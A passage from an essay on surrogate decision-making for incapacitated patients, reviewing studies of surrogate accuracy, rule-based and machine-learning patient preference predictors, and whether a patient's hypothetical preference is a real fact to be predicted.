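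This antecedent assumes much less than the founders' clause. It supposes that the patient has regained her ordinary ability to decide, without adding full information or unlimited time. We can also partly test surrogates by asking people who are still well what they would want and checking whether their surrogates can predict the answers.

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies of this kind, with 151 hypothetical scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. In one scenario, a stroke has left the patient in a coma and unable to breathe without a machine, and she will probably not recover. Surrogates had to predict what she would have told her doctor to do if her heart stopped. Overall, surrogates predicted patients' answers correctly 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them or had discussed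 her wishes with them beforehand.

A coin toss would answer a yes-or-no question correctly half the time, and people who know what most patients want can do better than that without knowing anything about a particular patient. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), by the same authors, tested a simple rule based on surveys of the American public. The rule predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance that she will be able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and will refuse it otherwise. In the scenarios that allowed a comparison, the rule was right in 78.5% of cases and the surrogates in 78.4%. The paper suggests that these scenarios may have been easier than average, because many involved familiar situations such as comas. Still, the surrogates' personal knowledge of the patients gave them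 no overall advantage over a rule that treated everyone alike.

Surrogates' accuracy varies widely between studies. In the studies reviewed in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, agreement between patients and surrogates ranged from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%. In a 1997 study of 60 pairs, accuracy ranged from 17% to 97% depending on the scenario. A 1994 study of 50 pairs found that surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences beforehand were more accurate, contrary to the overall result of the 2006 review. An earlier review cited in *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* found higher accuracy when the scenarios were more extreme and when people had to choose one of the answers offered. Forcing a choice prevents people from answering "I don't know", which may be the most honest answer for some patients.

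Some researchers hope that computers can do better. Starke and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, built a predictor from survey data on 1,811 Swiss participants. Its accuracy reached 70.6%, according to Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. That is close to the 68% in the 2006 review, although the two figures come from different people and questions. Earp and colleagues had proposed a more personal predictor in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024). It would be a large language model, a program that learns to produce text from vast numbers of examples, trained further on material such as the patient's own emails and medical records. They had not finished a detailed prototype by April 2026. They are encouraged by a study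 outside medicine in which a model that drew on interviews predicted people's preferences, attitudes and values with about 85% accuracy, which they say is close to how consistently people repeat their own answers two weeks later.

### Accurate about what?

*Patient preference predictors revisited* describes the aim of this research as getting closer to patients' "true, albeit often unknown" preferences. This treats a patient's preference as something that exists but is unknown, like the result of the coin toss that Tweedledee and Tweedledum could not see. A team designing a program to help with resuscitation decisions found the aim harder to define. They explain in a post on a BMJ blog that they had to ask whether the program should predict the instruction a patient had on record or the one she would have wanted, which hospitals do not record.

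The tests of surrogates avoid this difficulty by using answers people actually gave. Shalowitz and colleagues explain that researchers cannot find out what incapacitated patients want, so they compare the surrogate's prediction with what the patient says about a hypothetical case. A score of 68% therefore means that these two actual answers matched 68% of the time. Even a perfect score would not show that there was a fact about what the patient would have chosen in a real coma.

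People's answers to hypothetical cases can also change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review of research on end-of-life preferences in which most patients' preferences were stable but about 30% changed theirs unpredictably. If 30% of patients reversed a yes-or-no answer between the test and the illness, a surrogate who knew all their original answers would match only 70% of the later ones. It would then be unclear whether she should aim for the earlier answer, the later one, or the one the patient would have given after thinking about both.

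Earp and colleagues accept that nobody can fully validate a prediction about an incapacitated patient. She may die without regaining capacity, and if she recovers, the illness may have changed what she wants. They regard this as a problem of knowledge for relatives and computers alike. They are right if she had a firm view and told nobody. But if she had never considered the question, and would have said yes to one doctor's wording and no to another's, better evidence about her would not reveal a single answer.

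A dispute about language models raises the same issue. Critics object that trivial changes to a question, such as more polite wording, can alter a model's prediction. Earp and colleagues reply that researchers can reduce this effect, for example by combining results from several wordings, and that people are susceptible to framing too. This is a fair reply to anyone who would rather have relatives predict the patient's choice. But if framing would have changed the patient's own answer, combining wordings gives at best the proportion of wordings to which she would have said yes. Doctors could use that proportion as a probability, but they would be wrong to report it as her decision.

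The communities could run a similar test by hiding some of the founders' recorded verdicts from historians and asking the historians to predict them. If the historians did well, an arbiter would have some reason to trust their view of what the founders would have said to the traveller. Nobody could run this test for full information and unlimited reflection, because the founders left no verdicts reached under those conditions.

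Some surrogates don't try to answer the counterfactual question. In interviews reported in *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, five of 26 experienced surrogates said they would not use a predictor because they decided according to the patient's best interests. Best interests is also a recognised standard in medical ethics, but normally a last resort. Funer and Hempeler describe a widely accepted order in which surrogates should follow the patient's expressed wishes if there are any, then her presumed preferences, and then, if nothing is known about her preferences or values, her best interests. Doctors therefore don't have to assume that every patient would have made a particular choice, because they can fall back on best interests.

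The two communities can't simply adopt this default, because they disagree about whether anything can benefit the colony. They could instead base their default on how likely it is that the colony can suffer, how badly it would suffer if it can, and how much of a burden gentle treatment would be for the keepers.
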